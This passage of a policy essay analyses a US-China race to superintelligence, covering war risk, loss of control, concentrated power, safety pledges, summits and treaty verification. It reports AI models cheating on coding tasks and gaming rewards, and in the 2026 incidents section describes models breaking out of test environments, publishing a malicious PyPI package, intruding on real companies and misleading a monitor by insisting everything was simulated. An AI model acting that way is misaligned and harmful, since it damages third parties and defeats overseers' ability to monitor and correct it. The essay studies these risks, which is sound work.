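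- The United States might hide its project, but such a large one would be hard to conceal, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

They too quickly dismiss the possibility that China is unaware of superintelligence's potential. Even then, the United States might race because it wants dominance, or because it expects China to become interested later. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, itself quotes Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of America's position after the Soviet collapse, which goes beyond self-defence.

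Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which players regularly ended up in direct military conflict when they fell behind. But players in a game do not risk their own cities, and Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war unlikely in their RAND analysis.

A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. Loss of control means humans can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, and it can learn to collect the reward in ways they never intended. Even when a model behaves well in training, developers do not know exactly which goals it has learned, so it may behave differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. More power would help it achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would usually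 prevent it from achieving that goal.

If AI can give a country a decisive advantage, this danger is greater for two reasons. An AI that could defeat any army in the world could also defeat its own country's army if it stopped obeying. And to get so far ahead of other countries' AI, it would have to improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to check that their methods of control still worked. Racing makes the problem harder because it rewards a country for moving people and chips from safety to making AI more capable. Katzke and Futerman argue only that people who expect a decisive advantage should worry more about loss of control than other people do, and they take no position on how likely it is.

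If the AI did obey, whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project director or a small group of officials, could overpower American courts, police and soldiers as well as foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people. An AI could perhaps refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. But which orders it should refuse is a political question, and the public would have no say in a fast, secret project.

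A concentration of power, unlike a nuclear war, would benefit some people. A president who expected to control the AI might not see this as a harm. China is not a democracy, so its leaders would not be putting one at risk, although they might fear that a rival faction would seize the system. The danger also depends on how a country organises its AI development. Several American companies now have models of similar ability, so none could easily dominate the others, but a single national project would remove that protection.

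| Barrier | Why a decisive advantage creates it | What the winner would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| War | A rival that understands the advantage has reason to attack before it exists | Finish without provoking an attack |
| Loss of control | The AI is stronger than any army and improves very fast | Learn to control it in very little time |
| Power concentrated at home | The AI can overpower domestic institutions too | Keep the people in charge of it accountable |

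A country has to get past all three barriers, so moderate risks add up. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all.

### Why a general lead is different

None of this is an argument against keeping a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman described in 2024 as the main aim of American policy. Having somewhat better AI in its factories and armed forces would not let the United States disarm China, so China has much less reason to risk a war over that lead. The people who run those systems could not overpower the rest of the country either, and losing control of one system would not leave a whole army powerless against it.

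It may be hard to pursue the general lead in AI without also entering the race to superintelligence. Companies use the same chips and data centres for both, and AI already helps to build its successors. The United States could come close to superintelligence just by improving its commercial models. Even if nobody in its government had decided to race, China might not believe that.

### Doubts about the prize

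Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the racers' assumptions in *Against racing to AGI*, but later question whether the winner would get a decisive advantage at all. If AI develops through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a large lead. Rivals can stay close by distilling or stealing the leader's models. AI companies' security is at about two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means resisting a determined attack by a leading state.

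An intelligence explosion could produce a big enough gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Their doubts partly undercut Katzke and Futerman's argument, because if superintelligence is less powerful than its advocates expect, losing control of it is less disastrous and China has less reason to attack. The two papers are more convincing when combined into a dilemma. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, racing to build it is extremely dangerous, and if it would not, there is less reason to race. Someone could still hope to win something valuable but not threatening enough to provoke a war, but that goal is close to a general lead in AI.

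*Against racing to AGI* also lists five separate ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned AI takes power.
- People misuse an AI that obeys them.
- One country attacks another to stop its AI project.
- Many smaller disruptions together cause societies to collapse.
- Competing organisations gradually hand over so much to AI that humans no longer make the important decisions.

Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned AI taking power. Addressing the other dangers also requires laws, agreements and stronger institutions. These take time to create, and faster computers don't make legislatures deliberate faster. A race also encourages secrecy, so the public would know less about what it needed to decide.

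Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. Rendall and colleagues name three main risks of a race: that the United States loses it, that it leads to war, and that humans lose control. They count losing as a reason not to race, even though a country that stays out can also fall behind, because they fear that an American race could provoke a rival into competing, and that the rival could then win.

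### Whether haste weakens safety

The danger of losing control depends partly on whether competition makes developers less careful. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect that it does. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only if developers can stop when the results are bad, which is harder in a race.

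People who favor moving fast reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that AI may do much of the safety research. Both points are reasonable, but developers in a race would also have a strong incentive to use the same AI to make models more capable.

Miles Brundage collected evidence from the industry for the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but two years later outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding models cheated on the problems people gave them. He also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google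 DeepMind all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if other developers did.

Semafor reports that Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its September 2023 pledge to stop training any model that passed certain danger thresholds unless adequate safeguards were in place. It quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too, saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold and that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It also said that American policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

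This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, but competition had also helped spread such promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. The executive's remark also doesn't show that China was the problem, since Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

### The 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

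In each of Anthropic's tests, a model had to hack into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

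Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

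These incidents fall short of full loss of control, because each involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task without trying to hide what it did. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. But a mistake in the test setup cannot explain all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which British government testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorised actions.

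The break-ins are even weaker evidence about the effects of haste. A developer with plenty of time could also misconfigure a test, and nobody has compared hurried developers with unhurried ones. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. So safety improved while companies were competing hard, although 30% is still high.

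This behaviour is relevant to a race between states because of the kind of work the models were doing. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use because customers do not normally ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Armed forces would ask for that, and would probably want a model without the usual safeguards. A military that rushed such a model into service might discover only during a crisis that the model attacks systems it was not ordered to attack.

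### Whether a lead can buy safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead can reduce the danger of haste because it has time to slow down at the critical moment, and the game model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support. But the six-month pause he had in mind could use up the whole American lead.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner relies on China to wait while America builds superintelligence and then to accept American terms. He also relies on the American government to use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Since then, however, the administration has told developers to hire outside safety auditors.

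Katzke and Futerman's point about war creates a deeper problem for Aschenbrenner. A lead long enough to allow a careful pause is also long enough to frighten China, while a shorter lead is less threatening but leaves little time to pause. Aschenbrenner could escape this problem only if China misjudged the lead or had no good way to attack. The objection applies less to Amodei's newer position because he no longer treats reaching superintelligence quickly as the aim.

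### Holding back alone

If one country holds back, a less careful one may just take the lead. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend its new policy. PC Gamer quotes it as saying that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The main weakness of the argument that racing defeats itself is that it shows winning is dangerous without showing that losing is tolerable. Katzke and Futerman recommend that both countries hold back, but that recommendation doesn't cover what the United States should do if China refuses. *Against racing to AGI* explicitly takes no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. It argues that no country is in that situation, because each country's choice affects what its rival does.

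China's published plans support that answer. But Beijing could decide to race in secret, and staying out of the race would not protect Americans from a Chinese AI that escaped control. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger if each country can see what the other is doing.

### If control proves easy

AI may also turn out to be easier to control than critics fear, though experts disagree. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that year that it was hard to be extremely confident either way.

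If superintelligence were easy to control, that would remove one barrier but could raise the other two. China would have more reason to fear an American superintelligence that reliably followed orders, and so would Americans who did not trust the people giving them. *Against racing to AGI* notes that evidence that AI will not take over by itself may make it more likely that someone uses it to take over. Developers might reduce that danger by building an AI that refuses to help with a coup, but this would work only if its owners wanted such an AI and could not change it later.

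### Preferring the gamble to defeat

Leaders could accept all these dangers and still choose to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it stops, China will build one instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considered those outcomes equally bad would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

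During the Second World War, scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. Many politicians might disagree. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. An article for the Lowy Institute warns that the threat of destruction does not deter leaders who think losing sovereignty would be worse. Abraham and colleagues at RAND expect incentives to keep favouring faster development.

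The example leaves out war and the concentration of power at home. Suppose the government also sees an 8% chance that its project will start a war and a 5% chance that someone will use the finished AI to seize power. If it considers these outcomes as bad as defeat, the total risk of going ahead rises to about 21%, slightly more than the risk of stopping. If the chance of war were 4%, the total would be about 18%, and the government should go ahead.

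Nobody can measure any of these risks to within a few percentage points. Katzke and Futerman therefore have good reason to say that people who expect a decisive advantage must also take its dangers seriously. Their stronger claim, that the dangers make racing a mistake, depends on estimates that experts disagree widely about.

The 20% chance that China will build superintelligence also depends partly on what the United States does. In Katzke and Futerman's original example, the United States would do better to stop once that chance fell below 10%.

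## Ways to limit the race

The United States and China could make their competition safer without trusting each other, for example by protecting their own data centres and models. Warning each other about accidents takes a little trust. Limiting how much computing each may use to train AI takes a great deal, unless inspectors can check that both are complying.

### What one country can do alone

Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would prepare to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whatever course the technology took. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

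One way to limit the race is to make each country's AI infrastructure harder to destroy, an idea inspired by the Cold War. In the 1950s the superpowers kept many of their nuclear bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Once they had missiles in submarines and hardened silos, neither had to rush to strike first in a crisis. A country with backup data centres and well-defended power stations could likewise watch its rival pull ahead for a few months without panicking. Resilience also makes restraint easier, because a country that would lose less by coming second can accept more uncertainty about what its rival is doing.

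Rideout would use money, chips and engineers that the United States could otherwise put into better models. China could adopt the same strategy, but it has few chips to spare for backups. The strategy also works only if defenders have time to respond. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power within months, spare data centres would be little help. They would not prevent loss of control either, since both countries would keep building more capable AI at the same speed.

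Tighter security around models can appeal both to people who want America to keep its lead, such as Aschenbrenner, and to people who favour restraint. For the second group, a laboratory that delays a model for six months of safety tests achieves little if a thief takes the weights on the first day and skips the tests. Security slows the leader's own research, since fewer people can see the weights or each other's results. It also makes it harder for the follower to catch up cheaply by stealing weights, although the follower can still distil any model it can use as a customer. But a closed laboratory also hides its progress and its accidents, and a rival that cannot tell how far a project has got may assume the worst.

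A company can also slow down by itself. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman scaled back OpenAI's development in September, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He did so without any agreement with China. A company that slows down loses revenue and gives its followers time to catch up. Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much the company has actually slowed.

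### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since neither had said he wanted AI to launch his country's missiles. The agreement included no way to check compliance, and it covered only the final decision, so AI could still mislead a leader earlier in a crisis by misreading radar data.

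Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced a dialogue on AI | When it would start |
| Washington, September | Both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and in how much detail |
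| Shenzhen, November | Trump said the leaders favoured minimum guardrails, and his treasury secretary said they wanted humans involved in military decisions | What the guardrails were, and how the military promise would work |

After the Beijing meeting, the United States did not at first match China's announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump said he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by bringing up American attacks on China.

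Trump did not expect much from the Washington summit. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same. But Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always remain under human control. Two days later both governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue scheduled for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

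In the dialogue's official name, the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, "super intelligence" means AI in general, not AI far more capable than humans. The two countries agreed on the term because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

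Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the Shenzhen meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". American forces in Iran probably met this standard, since people were involved in choosing the targets that Maven suggested, even if they had only minutes for each. To prevent another strike like the one on the school in Minab, the agreement would have to specify how much time and information a person needs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

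Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and the Strait of Hormuz.

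The incident channel could be the most useful result. If an American model escaped from a test, as several did in 2026, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a quick call, American officials could explain what had happened and help both countries stop the model. But Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. The country making the call would have to admit a failure and might reveal what its newest model can do. This would usually hurt the country in the lead more, because it has more secrets to protect.

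A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese analysts have long worried that crisis hotlines make an accident less likely to turn into a war, and so encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China.

### Sharing safety research

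Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help both, because a model from either country that escaped control could harm people in the other. The leading country would probably contribute more, since its laboratories encounter new dangers first. The follower would have to reveal how well its models perform.

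Safety research can also help a rival build better AI. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and a test for whether a model can design a biological weapon contains clues about how to design one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that two kinds of work are suitable for cooperation: shared protocols and methods of verifying agreements. Work on verification is also useful because any later treaty would depend on it.

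None of this has slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because they value AI as a means of competing.

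### A moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported doing so and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

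A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored training above 10²². The limit is very low. Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report training runs to the government only if they used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer by other means, such as more efficient training methods. People could keep using existing AI.

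If the two countries are in a stag hunt, good inspections might be enough to sustain such a treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty would also need penalties, which inspectors could trigger by reporting a violation.

Yonadav Shavit explained how inspections might work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. This would let them verify what the chips had done without taking away the developer's model or data.

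Inspectors could also look for the buildings and electricity that training requires. The table gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. The table also assumes 90 days of training and 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Calculations used in training | H100 chips needed | Electricity needed |
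|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 320 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 55 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | About 320,000 | 550 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the large power lines and cooling equipment that a 550-megawatt site needs, but a half-megawatt site uses no more power than a large office building might. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit would therefore depend almost entirely on counting chips, so the treaty would require anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility.

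### Where cheating could hide

Many chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ calculations or about 20 of 10²⁶. Inspectors can count TSMC's output in Taiwan, but to count Huawei's chips they would need Beijing's permission to enter Chinese factories. American export controls have made this part of verification harder by giving China more reason to build its own supply chain.

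A cheater could also hide forbidden work among permitted work. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks much like answering customers' questions. Shavit's snapshots might reveal that a model's weights were changing, but an electricity meter would not. A developer might divide the work among several sites, or spread it over a year instead of three months and use a quarter as many chips.

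Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, which about 4,000 chips could do in 90 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop researchers from finding better methods. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a new method may start as one person's idea.

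The two countries would also disagree about what kind of limit was fair. The United States would lose more from an equal ceiling on training, since it could not use its sevenfold advantage in compute to train larger models than China's. China would lose more from a freeze at each country's current level, which would make its second place permanent. China already refuses to negotiate three-way nuclear reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Japan accepted a similar inequality in 1922, when a naval treaty allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan abandoned the system in the 1930s.

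Governments also do not yet have the political will to adopt a moratorium, as the draft treaty's designers acknowledge. The SAFE AI Act would at least give the US government the legal power to limit how fast capabilities grow, which it would need to carry out such a treaty.

### Whether a forbidden project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because they think a project to build superintelligence would be so large that inspectors could easily tell it from civilian AI.

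In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, take nearly the opposite view and say military AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities with few other uses, so inspectors can look for those and leave the rest of the economy alone. Military AI may use the same model and chips as a bank or a hospital. To be sure nobody was cheating, inspectors would need access to much of each country's economy and armed forces. Governments would refuse because that access would expose commercial and military secrets, but with less access, inspectors would miss violations.

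The history of biological weapons supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the equipment for growing dangerous bacteria resembles that used to make vaccines.

The two views conflict less than they seem to because they are about different things. Vaynman and Volpe write about how armed forces use AI, while Katzke and Futerman write about a single, exceptionally large project to build it. A national project that moved chips from companies to guarded sites would probably stand out. But a government does not need a separate project if its companies are already approaching superintelligence through commercial work. Inspectors would then have to judge the purpose of a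 company's research, which brings back the problem of secrets.

Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore applies better to China, where the state would probably have to gather chips from several companies, than to the United States. Beijing would find it harder to tell whether OpenAI was building a better product or something that could overpower China.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of restricting AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that set common standards and enforced them by deciding who could share in its benefits. Military systems might have to run on distinctive hardware, follow particular safety procedures or carry watermarks, which are hidden marks that inspectors can check. Once inspectors could tell military systems from civilian ones, governments could negotiate limits on military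 AI without opening their whole economies to inspection.

A treaty relies on governments to control their companies, but the cartel would give companies their own reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that meet the standards, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help members with the cost of compliance. In the same collection, Miles Brundage also calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives.

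The leading country's armed forces would have to stop using unmodified commercial models. The Pentagon connected Claude to Maven instead of building its own model. Separate military versions would cost more and arrive later. China would face a similar problem because it encourages its armed forces to use civilian technology. China would also have to accept standards that American companies would probably play a large part in writing. Smaller countries and companies outside the cartel might reasonably see it as a way for the leaders to protect their profits.

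The main weakness is that software labels are easy to leave off. An army could show inspectors its marked systems and secretly run an ordinary open-weight model on ordinary chips. Distinctive hardware would be harder to fake, but it would not stop anyone from also using civilian hardware. The cartel might still make cheating riskier, since a company that helped an army evade the rules could lose its other customers.

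The cartel also does little to limit the race to superintelligence. A laboratory could comply with every rule on military systems while its AI designed more and more capable successors for civilian use. If one of these successors became able to disable a rival's weapons, it would be a military system even if it were labeled civilian. The cartel could therefore reduce the danger of war between two countries with similar AI, but only a limit on development itself would stop either country from trying to get far ahead of the other.
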